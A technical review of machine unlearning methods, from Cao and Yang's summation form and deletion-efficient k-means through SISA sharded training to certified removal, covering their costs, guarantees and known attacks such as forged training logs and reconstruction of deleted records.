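# Exact and certified machine unlearning, from Cao and Yang to SISA and large language models

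## 2015 to 2019: the first definitions, and deletion from simple models

Machine unlearning means updating a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data. Training computes a model's parameters from records such as emails, purchases and medical histories, and the parameters retain information about those records. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) points out that deleting a user's row from the database keeps it out of future models but leaves its influence on existing ones.

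In 2015 Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* and gave several reasons for wanting it. One was privacy. Researchers had worked backwards from the recommendations of the book site LibraryThing to infer six purchases per user, with 90% accuracy, for over a million users. Another was security, since an attacker who slips bad samples into a malware detector's training data weakens the detector until someone removes the samples and their effects. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) add a third case, from research on human subjects. *Making AI Forget You* opens with an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, which stores genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. Some participants had withdrawn, so researchers could no longer use their data, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers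 on Biobank records.

The obvious remedy is to delete the records and retrain from scratch on what remains. Nobody disputes that this works, so it is the standard for judging every other method. But each deletion request then takes as much computation as the original training.

Methods that try to use less computation than retraining from scratch fall into three classes. Exact unlearning produces a model with the same probability distribution as one retrained from scratch without the deleted data. Certified removal produces a model whose distribution is provably close to that one, within limits called epsilon and delta. Approximate unlearning is checked only by tests of the resulting model, with no proof about its distribution. Usage varies, and *Machine Unlearning of Federated Clusters* (Pan, Sima and colleagues, 2022) counts certified removal as approximate. The definitions use distributions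 because most training involves chance, such as random starting values, so two runs on the same data can give different models and there is no single retrained model to compare with.

### Deletion by subtraction

Cao and Yang's method works by keeping the learner away from individual records. They borrowed the idea from statistical query learning, a theoretical setting in which an algorithm may ask only for averages. It submits some function g of a record and its label, and receives an estimate of the average of g over the training data. An average is a sum divided by a count, so an algorithm of this kind depends on the data only through a handful of sums:

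Gₖ = Σ gₖ(x), for k = 1, …, m, with x running over the training records.

The model is then Learn(G₁, …, Gₘ). Cao and Yang save the sums alongside the model. To delete a record x, they subtract gₖ(x) from each sum and run Learn again. If the algorithm fixes all its queries in advance, the new sums equal those that retraining would compute, so the new model is the retrained model. This is faster than retraining because m is a small constant, so the subtraction takes the same time for a thousand records as for a billion.

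Naive Bayes, a simple classifier once common in spam filters, shows the whole thing in miniature. Suppose the training data are 1,000 emails, 400 of them spam, and 120 of the spam emails contain the word "prize". The filter estimates the chance that a spam email contains "prize" as 120/400, or 0.300. Now delete one of those 120 emails. Both counters drop by one and the estimate becomes 119/399, about 0.298. For a word that did not occur in the deleted email, only the denominator changes. The overall share of spam goes from 400/1,000 to 399/999. (Cao and Yang's printed formula for this last step keeps the old total, N, in the denominator. It looks like a slip, since they use N − 1 for the word frequencies.)

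Real systems often use the training data to choose their features, so a deleted record can still affect which features are chosen. The same bookkeeping handles this when the choice depends on counts. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, scores each feature by how many malicious and benign samples contain it and how many don't. Cao and Yang store those four counts, update them when a sample is deleted, and recompute the scores.

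Because computers round, subtracting one term from a stored total may not give exactly the same result as summing the remaining terms again. Cao and Yang saw differences below one in a million in their recommendation system. *Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Reddy, S K and colleagues, 2026) avoids these differences by keeping sums as exact integers, so that subtracting a record precisely undoes adding it.

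### Learners that ask as they go

In many algorithms, each query depends on the results of earlier ones. Gradient descent, which improves a model by repeated small corrections, computes each correction at the current parameters. The clustering method k-means is similar: it starts with k centres, assigns each record to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until nothing changes. Removing one record may shift the first round of averages, which may change the assignments and every later round. The sums saved from those later rounds would then be sums of the wrong functions.

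For this adaptive case, Cao and Yang take the final state of the old training run, subtract the deleted record's contribution, and continue training on the remaining data until the algorithm converges again. The old solution is usually close to a new one, so this takes few steps.

The resumed run gives the same model as retraining if the problem has a single optimum and both runs reach it. Cao and Yang put support vector machines, a family of classifiers, among the problems with a single optimum. Their argument is weaker for k-means, which can settle into many solutions. They observe that if the algorithm might have picked the resumed state as a random start, then some retraining run would have started there and reached the same solution. This satisfies their criterion, under which unlearning is complete if the result is consistent with one of the possible retrained models.

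But resuming may produce a solution far more often than retraining would, even if both can produce it. For example, k-means might always end in solution B on the full data, but without Alice's record end in A nine times out of ten and in B once. If resuming from B after deleting her record always stays at B, an observer who sees B has good evidence that her record was once there. In practice, retraining may not even be able to start from the resumed state, because the usual seeding method, k-means++, picks actual records as its starting centres, while the resumed centres are averages, which will rarely coincide with records.

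Exact methods for adaptive queries came later. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) uses the fact that when two distributions overlap heavily, a sample from one can usually serve as a sample from the other. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) applies this to queries that compute sums. Training adds random noise to each answer and saves the result. On deletion, the algorithm rechecks the saved answers in order, keeping each with a probability that depends on how likely it was under the old sum and under the new one. At the first rejection, it substitutes a corrected answer and retrains from that point. This method is exact, but it requires the model to have been trained with noise from the start.

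Cao and Yang tested their methods on four existing systems, with changes of 21 to 302 lines of code in each.

| System | Task | Unlearning | Retraining | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zozzle | JavaScript malware | 987 ms | 1 day 2 hours | 100% |
| LensKit | film recommendations | 45 s | 4 min 56 s | 100% |
| Spam filter | social-network spam | 21.5 ms | 30 min | 99.4% |
| PJScan | PDF malware | 156 ms | 157 ms | 100% |

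Zozzle gains the most from unlearning. Cao and Yang polluted its training data, which cut its detection rate from 93.1% to 37.8%, and unlearning the polluted samples brought it back to 93.1%. The 987 ms is the time to unlearn one sample. The time grows with the number deleted, and retraining is faster once that number passes 63% of the training set. LensKit gains much less because it stores a similarity score for every pair of films, so deleting one rating means going over the whole table. PJScan saves no time, but only because its data set held 65 files and starting the program took most of the time. The training itself fell from 42 iterations to an average of 2.4.

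Unlike the others, the spam filter is an example of approximate unlearning in the terms used here. Cao and Yang could not put its decision tree into summation form, so they fed the unwanted samples, with their labels reversed, to a different tree-building algorithm. This counteracts the samples instead of removing them. The old and new filters agreed on 99.4% of test messages.

### Equality in distribution

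Ginart and colleagues closed the loophole about likelihood. Let A be a training algorithm, possibly random, and D a data set. Write D₋ᵢ for D without record i. A deletion operation R takes the data, the trained model and the index i, and it counts as valid only if

R(D, A(D), i) has the same distribution as A(D₋ᵢ), for every D and every i.

In the example above, an operation that returned B every time would fail, because retraining returns B only one time in ten. The definition allows extra material, such as partial computations, to be saved with the model to help with later deletions. It does not require secrecy. As Ginart and colleagues note, a system that published its entire data set could still support deletion in this sense. Retraining from scratch always meets the definition, so the only open question is how efficiently data can be deleted.

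They measured the average computation per deletion request by training once on n records, processing m deletions one at a time, and dividing the total work by m. Training has to read every record at least once, so no method can average less than n/m per request, up to a constant factor. With a million records and a thousand requests, this lower bound is about a thousand record-reads per request, compared with roughly a million for retraining each time. An algorithm that reaches the lower bound is called "deletion efficient".

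Their paper proposes four design principles for getting there:

- **Linearity**: build the model from sums or linear algebra, so that a formula can take one record out. Cao and Yang's summation form is the plainest case.
- **Laziness**: put off computation until someone asks for a prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier just looks up similar stored records, so deleting the record finishes the job.
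- **Modularity**: let each part of the computation depend on only part of the data, and redo only the parts that a deletion touches. SISA, a later method of sharded retraining, applies this to neural networks.
- **Quantization**: round the model to a coarse grid, so that removing one record usually leaves it exactly where it was.

### Two ways to delete from k-means

Quantized k-means uses the last of these. It starts from k-means++ seeds and runs ordinary k-means, but after each round it shifts a grid with spacing ε by a new random amount and snaps every centre to the nearest grid point. The algorithm saves the centres, the shifts and the cluster sizes, stabilizes very small clusters by averaging in their previous centres, and stops early if the fit gets worse.

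To delete a record, the algorithm first checks whether the record was one of the seeds, and retrains if it was. Otherwise, for each saved round, it computes where the record's cluster centre would have been without that record and snaps the result to the same grid. If the snapped centre differs from the saved one in any round, the algorithm retrains. Otherwise it keeps the centres and updates only the saved statistics.

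For example, a cluster of 1,000 records on a line might have an average of 0.437, which rounds to 0.4 on a grid with points at 0.4, 0.5 and so on. Deleting a record at 0.9 lowers the average to 0.4365, which still rounds to 0.4, so no retraining is needed. If the average had been 0.4501, it would have rounded to 0.5, and the same deletion would have lowered it to 0.4496, which rounds to 0.4, forcing a full retraining.

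The proof that this is exact has a repairable gap. When the check fails, the published procedure retrains with new random shifts, and the proof treats the outcome as independent of whether the check failed. Suppose the spacing is 1 and a deletion moves a centre from 0 to 0.1. Retraining from scratch would place the snapped centre uniformly between −0.4 and 0.6, so it would be above 0.5 in 10% of runs. Under the published procedure, the original snapped centre lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and is kept if the check passes. It can end up above 0.5 only if the check fails (a 10% chance) and the new shift then puts it there (another 10%), so this happens in 1% of runs. Reusing the saved shift restores the correct 10% and adds no computation.

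Restarting all the seeds whenever the deleted record is among them causes a similar problem, because it slightly skews which seeds survive. Pan and colleagues keep the seeds drawn before the deleted one, redraw only the rest, and prove that the resulting seeds have the correct distribution. Reddy and colleagues reuse the random seed throughout, and their replay reproduced fresh training exactly in all 810 comparisons of their main tests.

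Divide-and-conquer k-means relies on modularity and has no check to go wrong. In the version that Ginart and colleagues tested, it works like this:

1. Assign each record at random to one of w groups.
2. Run k-means separately in each group, which gives w × k centres.
3. Run k-means on those centres, and return the k final ones.

A deletion reruns the record's own group and then the last step. The other groups never saw the record. Each record's group was an independent random draw, so removing one record leaves the distribution of the rest as it was. (The number of groups must not shift with every deletion, so the method rounds it to a power of two.)

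Both guarantees assume that deletion requests do not depend on the model. Someone who can see which group each record is in can break the equality for divide-and-conquer by repeatedly deleting from the same group. Someone who knows the seeds can delete them one after another and force quantized k-means to retrain every time. Ginart and colleagues defined a "robust" deletion that holds against such adversaries but left the general problem open. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argued that existing deletion methods were inadequate even when requests do not depend on the model.

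In their benchmark, Ginart and colleagues trained each method once and then sent it 1,000 random deletion requests. The baseline was ordinary k-means, retrained for every request. The loss columns give each method's k-means error divided by the baseline's, so 1.10 means the error was 10% higher.

| Data set | Records | Dimensions | Quantized: speed-up | Quantized: loss | Divide-and-conquer: speed-up | Divide-and-conquer: loss |
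|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celltype | 12,009 | 10 | 163× | 1.16 | 16× | 1.44 |
| Covtype | 15,120 | 52 | 13× | 1.03 | 13× | 1.02 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2× | 1.11 | 25× | 1.01 |
| Postures | 74,975 | 15 | 64× | 1.01 | 23× | 1.03 |
| Gaussian | 100,000 | 25 | 526× | 1.02 | 34× | 1.00 |
| Botnet | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584× | 1.02 | 71× | 1.12 |

On Botnet, a dataset of network-traffic statistics, the average time per request fell from 608 seconds to about one. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, quantized k-means only about doubled the speed, and its clustering was 11% worse. Most of the quality losses were small, but on Celltype, the smallest dataset, divide-and-conquer raised the error by 44%, and its agreement with the true cell types fell from 0.36 to 0.29 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

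MNIST's high dimension explains the collapse on that dataset. A centre with d coordinates has d chances to cross a grid boundary, and the distance that one deleted record can move it grows with √d. The bound on the chance of retraining is therefore proportional to d^1.5/n divided by the grid spacing, where n is the number of records. The value of d^1.5/n is about 0.37 for MNIST and 0.0012 for Botnet, a factor of 300. A coarser grid makes retraining less likely but reduces accuracy. The rule of thumb that Ginart and colleagues used for the spacing gives 1/8 on MNIST and 1/32 on Botnet, so the model still kept retraining on MNIST even with the coarser grid.

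The speed-up from divide-and-conquer depends mostly on how many records each deletion has to revisit. On MNIST, the rule for w gives 32 groups, so a deletion reruns the clustering on about 1,900 records and then on 320 centres, which together equal roughly a twenty-seventh of the data. The measured speed-up was 25-fold.

These gains came from changing the learner so that a deletion would affect little of it. Without such a change, exact deletion can save little time. Reddy and colleagues cluster data held by several institutions, using unquantized refinement rounds in which every remaining record must be reassigned to its nearest centre. With these rounds, exact replay was only about 6% faster than retraining when individual records were deleted. It was 36 times faster when a whole institution withdrew and the model used no refinement rounds.

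Deletion methods were even less developed for neural networks. Ginart and colleagues acknowledged that quantization does poorly when a model has very many parameters relative to its data. They had only suggestions for deep networks: rounding the gradient updates, using larger batches and taking fewer steps. They also thought approximate deletion might succeed on large neural models where exact methods fell short.

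## From 2019: SISA, or retraining only part of the model

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed an exact method for neural networks in the same year that one appeared for k-means. The method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, limits each record's effect to a small part of the model, so that deleting a record means retraining only that part. There is no need to calculate how the record changed the network's parameters.

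Bourtoule and colleagues concluded that Cao and Yang's saved sums would not work for deep networks. Gradient descent uses adaptive queries, and over thousands of them the updated model can drift without limit from the retrained one. Nobody knew an efficient way to train a deep network from queries fixed in advance. They also considered differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one record can change the distribution of a training procedure's output. But that limit has to stay above zero for the model to learn anything, and they wanted a deleted record to contribute nothing at all.

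### The four parts

SISA first divides the training data at random into disjoint parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each, so each record directly affects only one model. This applies the idea behind divide-and-conquer k-means to neural networks.

SISA trains its models in isolation, without exchanging gradients, so each record influences only the model trained on it. Ordinary distributed training also splits data between machines, but the machines exchange gradients, so every record soon influences every copy of the model. Isolation also rules out boosting, a way of combining models in which each new one is trained to focus on the mistakes of earlier ones.

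Slicing reduces retraining within a shard. Suppose a shard has four slices. Its model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, then on 1 to 3, then on all four, and the provider saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice. If Alice's record is in slice 3, the provider goes back to the checkpoint from before slice 3 and repeats the last two stages without her record. This is exact only if the checkpoint was saved before the model first trained on her record. Later checkpoints contain traces of the record, so the provider has to replace them. Slicing only helps learners that can continue from a saved state, as gradient descent can. A decision tree's splits depend on all the data, so adding a slice means building a new tree.

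Aggregation combines the models' predictions, most simply by majority vote, which has no parameters to unlearn. Bourtoule and colleagues also tried training a controller to choose which model to rely on for each input, but the controller would have learned from the same records and might have needed retraining too. The small gain in accuracy didn't justify this possible extra retraining.

After a deletion, all but one of the models have never been trained on the record, and the remaining one is retrained as it would have been in a fresh run. For the result to be exact in distribution, the shards must also have the same distribution as those a fresh run would draw. Assigning records to shards independently at random ensures this, as in divide-and-conquer k-means. The even split that Bourtoule and colleagues describe does not quite meet this condition, because two deletions from the same shard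 leave it two records smaller than its neighbours, which a fresh even split would never produce. With tens of thousands of records per shard, this hardly matters in practice.

### What a deletion costs

Bourtoule and colleagues counted the records that pass through retraining, after checking that training time rises in proportion to that number. With N records and S equal shards, the first request retrains one model on N/S − 1 records. By the i-th request, the average shard has already lost (i − 1)/S records, so that request costs N/S − 1 − (i − 1)/S on average. Adding up K requests gives

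K(N/S − 1) − K(K − 1)/(2S),

which is close to KN/S as long as K is small compared with N. With a million records and 20 shards, each request costs about 50,000 records, a twentieth of full retraining.

A provider can also collect K requests and handle them together. A given shard escapes one request with probability 1 − 1/S, and all K with probability (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. The expected cost of the batch is therefore

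N(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K,

where the last term takes off the deleted records themselves. In the same example, a batch of ten requests retrains about 40% of the data. A batch of sixty retrains about 95%, at which point the provider might as well start again.

The gain fades near K = 3S for any reasonable number of shards, because (1 − 1/S)³ˢ is close to e⁻³, or 5%. At that point the average shard receives three requests per batch. The gain therefore depends mainly on the size of a shard multiplied by the rate of deletion, and the size of the whole data set matters little in itself.

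Slicing saves less than sharding because nearly every deletion repeats the late stages, which take longest because they revisit all the earlier slices. If each of R stages makes the same number of passes through its data, a deletion in slice r repeats a share 1 − r(r − 1)/(R(R + 1)) of the shard's training. Averaged over all slices, this share is 2/3 + 1/(3R), so the expected speed-up from slicing alone stays below 1.5 times. With twenty slices, it is already 1.46 times. The gain shrinks further when deletions are handled in a batch, since the provider must go back to the earliest slice that any request touches.

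SISA needs extra storage because it saves a copy of the parameters for each slice, or 1,000 copies for 20 shards of 50 slices. Bourtoule and colleagues thought the extra storage was worthwhile, since cloud storage cost two to six cents per gigabyte per month and the cheapest graphics processors cost 25 cents an hour.

### Speed against accuracy

Their main experiments used 20 shards and 50 slices, handled the requests as one batch, and compared SISA with retraining a single model once. The column for sharding alone uses the batch formula above to estimate how much of the gain comes from sharding.

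| Data set | Records | Requests | Measured speed-up | Sharding alone, by formula | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 250,000 | 8 | 4.63× | 3.0× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 604,833 | 18 | 2.45× | 1.7× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,281,167 | 39 | 1.36× | 1.2× | 19.45 points (top-5) |

The formula predicts most of the decline in speed-up without accounting for task difficulty, so the decline doesn't show that SISA is slower on harder tasks. The requests made up about 0.003% of each data set, so larger data sets meant more requests to the same 20 shards. With only four requests on a smaller version of ImageNet, the speed-up was 8.01 times.

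SISA loses more accuracy on harder tasks. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, and a loss of 19.45 points on that measure is severe. ImageNet has roughly 1,280 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, so splitting it 20 ways leaves each model about 64 per class. A model trained on so little data is a "weak learner", and voting recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Averaging the models' full predictions instead of counting votes reduced the average top-5 loss from 16.14 points to 11.77. Even on easy tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than five points.

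Bourtoule and colleagues also tested a crude alternative that trains on one shard and discards the rest of the data. By their formulas, this takes 1/S as much computation as SISA when requests arrive one at a time, because most requests concern data outside that shard. It was also less accurate, so SISA is only worth using where that difference in accuracy matters.

Transfer learning, in which a network trains on public data before adapting to a specific task, closed most of the gap. When they adapted a network trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using ten shards, it lost about 4 points in top-1 accuracy and under 1 point in top-5 compared with a single model. Without pretraining, the same split can make a model much less accurate. In *IDSISA*, Deeraj, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network on CIFAR-100 in ten shards, and it classified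 only about 21% of test images correctly. But SISA's guarantee doesn't cover the pretrained base. SISA can delete a CIFAR-100 image exactly, but deleting an ImageNet photograph would mean retraining the base and everything built on it.

### Choosing which records share a shard

Random sharding spreads deletions as widely as possible, which is the worst arrangement if some people are much more likely than others to request deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues suggested sorting records by their probability of deletion and filling each shard until its expected number of requests reaches a limit. This groups the records most likely to be deleted in a few small shards.

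Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company operating in three countries. One country held 10% of the records, and its residents were five to ten times as likely to request deletion as the others. Grouping records by their likelihood of deletion produced 19 shards and reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy on SVHN fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. The grouping also creates a fairness problem, because people whom a model treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw, and their records would be confined to a few small models with less influence on the result.

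*IDSISA*, posted in November 2026, tries to fix both the scattering of requests and the weak learners. Before sharding, it trains a quick model on all the data, estimates each record's influence on that model, and uses the estimates to group similar, influential records. After a deletion, it trains the affected shards' models partly on the predictions of the unaffected ones, a technique called distillation.

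The gains are modest so far. When Deeraj and colleagues deleted 500 randomly chosen images from CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, the request affected eight of ten shards instead of all ten. After they deleted a whole class, accuracy on the other classes was 84.7%, against 83.2% for ordinary SISA. Across five combinations of network and data, unlearning ranged from 6.4% faster than SISA to 6.7% slower. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that a typical request touches two to four shards instead of eight or nine. They did not test transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

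IDSISA also gives up part of the guarantee, because distillation breaks the isolation between shards. If shard A's model was distilled into shard B's, a later deletion from A means retraining B's model too, along with any model that B's was distilled into. Deeraj and colleagues prove that following these links removes the deleted record from all later retraining. They call this "causal" exactness and do not claim that the result has the same distribution as a retrained model. The shard assignments also leak information about the deleted record, because they come from a model trained on it and the method does not recompute them.

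### When requests depend on the model

Even without these additions, SISA's guarantee relies on the same assumption as the k-means methods, that deletion requests do not depend on the model. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, point out that this is unrealistic, since people may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals about them.

Their clearest counterexample has two copies of every record, three shards, and models that only check whether a record was in their training data. The majority vote is right only if the two copies landed in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. Suppose the owners of all the records the vote gets right now ask for deletion. Every remaining record has both copies in one shard, so the vote gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would reshuffle the shards, and the vote would again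 be right about two-thirds of the time.

Gupta and colleagues found the same failure with real networks on three image data sets. Networks tend to be overconfident about records they trained on, so the confidence of the published models indicated which shard a record was probably in. They deleted records that seemed to belong to half of the shards, then checked whether the models for those shards had become less accurate than the others. Under full retraining this would happen half the time, but under SISA it happened detectably more often.

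Gupta and colleagues propose hiding the random choices that produced the shards. The provider keeps the models private and adds noise to the combined predictions, so that the answers satisfy differential privacy with respect to those random choices rather than, as is usual, the records. The ordinary guarantee then also covers requests that depend on the answers, in a slightly weaker form. Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, and when it runs out the provider must retrain everything with fresh shards. Gupta and colleagues admit that their bounds are too loose to be useful in most realistic settings. In their experiments, though, modest noise during training was enough to defeat the attack, with accuracy only a little below SISA's. Deterministic methods don't have this problem because they have no random choices to expose.

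*Forget Unlearning* proves that a method can meet an even stricter version of their definition and still expose a deleted record. Other people's requests may have depended on that record while it was still in the model, so the set of remaining data can encode it, even if the model is perfectly retrained on that set. Preventing this requires differential privacy with respect to the records themselves.

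### Proving that the record is gone

SISA also assumes an honest provider. A user who receives a new model, or is told that there is one, has no obvious way to check that it was retrained without the deleted data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that inspecting the parameters cannot prove this, because training on different data can produce the same model.

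A training log can't prove that a provider has unlearned a record either. The log lists the checkpoints and the batch of records used between each pair, so an auditor can repeat any step. But a step of gradient descent depends only on the average gradient over its batch, and another batch can have nearly the same average. A dishonest provider could therefore keep the old model and submit a forged log in which the deleted record never appears. Thudi and colleagues tested this with a small network on MNIST. Using batches of 1,000, they found substitute batches that reproduced a step to within about one part in a million, measured as distance between parameters. They concluded that a provider can claim to have unlearned only by showing that it ran a suitable algorithm.

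This doesn't change the definition of exact unlearning, which concerns the distribution a procedure produces rather than one set of parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues had suggested that authorities could audit a provider's code. The practical dispute is over how easily a forger would escape detection. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the small differences that appear when someone honestly repeats a training step. Existing forgeries produced larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor who set a sensible tolerance would catch them.

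Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason to expect forging to stay hard. For a tolerance ε, they show that the volume of possible records that could replace a given one is at most a multiple of ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in a record and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the record barely affects the gradient. This bound is very small when ε is small and d is large. But a forger would search for such records rather than pick them at random. Dixit and colleagues reply that records found this way would look unnatural, so statistical tests could flag them. That argument is weaker against Thudi and colleagues' forgeries, which recombined ordinary MNIST images. Measuring the error of each step is a better defence in that case.

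Cryptography provides stronger evidence of unlearning but is harder to put into practice. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider convince an auditor that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, describes a scheme for SISA that runs in a protected area of the processor and tracks which records affected each shard's model. But according to *ZK-APEX* (2025), proofs of full retraining are impractical to generate. Such evidence also suits systems that plan for it before training, as *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes, and is much harder to add after a deletion request arrives.

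### Comparing the old model with the new

A deletion that was actually carried out and audited can still expose the person who requested it. Someone who has the models from before and after the deletion knows that the deleted record caused the difference between them.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, studied this with models so simple that they normally leak very little. On a linear model predicting income, standard attacks did barely better than chance at telling whether someone's record was in the training data. The researchers then deleted one record at a time, retrained fully, and tried to reconstruct the record from the model's parameters before and after deletion, together with public data of the same kind. The reconstruction was nearly perfect for linear regression, and for simple image classifiers it produced pictures that closely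 resembled the deleted ones. Deleting these records therefore put people's privacy at greater risk than leaving the records in the training data.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found a related effect in language models. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7b on three public benchmarks, then repeated the fine-tuning without 10% of the data. An attacker who knew the first half of each deleted passage tried to recover the rest. The table gives the share of passages recovered in full.

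| Benchmark | Model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama2-7b | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama2-7b | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama2-7b | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

An attacker could extract almost nothing from the new model alone, which is all that exact unlearning guarantees. For Llama2-7b, most of the leaked data could already be extracted from the old model, and comparing the two models added a few points. For Phi-1.5, the comparison increased the amount extracted by a factor of roughly two or more. A provider that never released its weights can withdraw the old model, although an attacker may have saved its output probabilities. If the weights were released, anyone may have kept a copy.

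Bertran and colleagues point to differential privacy as the protection, because it limits how much any one record can affect either model, and so how much the difference between the models can reveal about that record. Bourtoule and colleagues were right that differential privacy cannot replace deletion, but a provider that publishes successive models may need both.

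## From 2019: certified removal, or hiding what a fast update leaves behind

Exact unlearning involves some retraining unless the model is simple enough to subtract the deleted data's contribution. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), first posted in 2019, proposes a slightly weaker guarantee. Its method makes a quick correction to the model and hides the remaining error under random noise, so that nobody can reliably tell the result from a retrained model.

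Let A be the training algorithm, D the data, x the record to delete and M the removal mechanism, which receives the trained model, the data and x. M performs ε-certified removal if, for every D, every x and every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

The top of the fraction is the chance that removal gives a model in T, and the bottom is the chance that retraining from scratch does. At ε = 0 the two must be equal, which is exact unlearning. At ε = 1 they can differ by a factor of up to about 2.7. Someone who starts at 50% on whether the provider removed Alice's record or never had it could then become at most 73% sure of either after seeing the model. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5%.

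That ratio is hard to control for extremely unlikely models, so Guo and colleagues also define (ε, δ)-certified removal, which adds a small allowance:

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ,

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. Roughly, δ is the chance that the limit set by ε fails.

### Why close parameters are not enough

Parameters close to the retrained ones can still reveal a deleted record, as Guo and colleagues show with linear regression. Suppose there are as many features as records, and record i has a 1 for feature i, zeros for the other features and a target value of i. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, gives feature i a non-zero weight only if record i is in the data. Retraining without record 7 therefore sets weight 7 to exactly zero. If a fast update leaves it at 0.001 instead, anyone who sees that weight knows that record 7 was in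 the original data. Adding noise much larger than 0.001 hides this, because a retrained model with the same noise would also have a non-zero weight there.

### A Newton step, then noise

The method works for linear models, such as logistic regression, whose loss is convex and has a single lowest point. Training minimises

L(w) = Σ ℓ(wᵀxᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

where n is the number of records and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. At the trained parameters w*, the gradient is zero. Take out the last record and its share of the weight decay, and the gradient becomes −Δ, where Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w*ᵀxₙ, yₙ). Newton's method treats the remaining loss as a perfect quadratic bowl and jumps to the bottom:

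w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data, which describes how the loss curves.

In least-squares regression the loss really is a quadratic bowl, so the jump lands exactly on the retrained parameters and removal needs no noise. In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way. The step misses slightly, and the gradient there is not quite zero. Guo and colleagues bound this leftover gradient for records of length at most 1. If no record's gradient is longer than C, the step is at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)) long. If γ limits how fast the second derivative of ℓ can change, the total curvature changes by at most γ(n − 1) times the length of the step. Multiplying that change by the length once more gives

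leftover gradient ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

To hide the leftover, the provider has to prepare during training, by adding a random linear term bᵀw to the loss. Each entry of b comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The term tilts the bowl at random, and a leftover gradient has the same effect as a slightly different tilt. If σ is large enough, the updated model could almost as easily have come from retraining with another b. (The proof treats the leftover as independent of b, which isn't quite right, since the leftover depends on the trained parameters and they depend on b. The later methods described below add noise to the updated parameters instead, which avoids the problem.)

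What each fast update leaves behind adds up over successive deletions. The noise can hide a total of up to σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). This limit is the removal budget, and when the next deletion would exceed it, the provider retrains from scratch with a new b.

For logistic regression, γ = 1/4 and C = 1. With λ = 0.01 and n − 1 = 1,000,000, the bound is 0.01 per deletion. If ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, then c is about 4.39, so allowing 100 deletions requires σ of about 4.39. This noise has a mild effect. In a model with 1,000 parameters, it typically shifts the trained parameters by no more than about 0.014 in total. With λ = 0.001, the bound rises to 1 per deletion, and 100 deletions require 100 times as much noise. Weaker weight decay also makes the parameters shift more for a given amount of noise, so the possible shift grows a thousandfold, to about 14.

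Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data and update step. On MNIST, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case one, but still far above the true leftover. Removing oddly shaped digits used the most budget, since the model had adjusted to them individually. Batching deletions saves work in SISA, but here the worst-case bound grows with the square of the batch size, so deleting ten records together can use 100 times as much budget as deleting one.

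### What it cost in practice

| Data set | Task | Features | Training | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | telling 3s from 8s | raw pixels | 15.6 s | 0.04 s |
| LSUN | types of scene | public network | 124 s | 0.48 s |
| SST | film reviews, good or bad | public language model | 61.5 s | 0.07 s |
| SVHN | house numbers | differentially private network | 1.5 h | 0.27 s |

On LSUN, with a million photographs and ε = 1, a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. On SST, where the ordinary model scored 89.0%, a small loss of accuracy also allowed many deletions.

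Both models were linear classifiers on top of a pretrained network. The certificate does not cover the pretrained network, and neither does SISA's guarantee. Guo and colleagues treat the networks as public, but the one used for LSUN was trained on a billion Instagram images.

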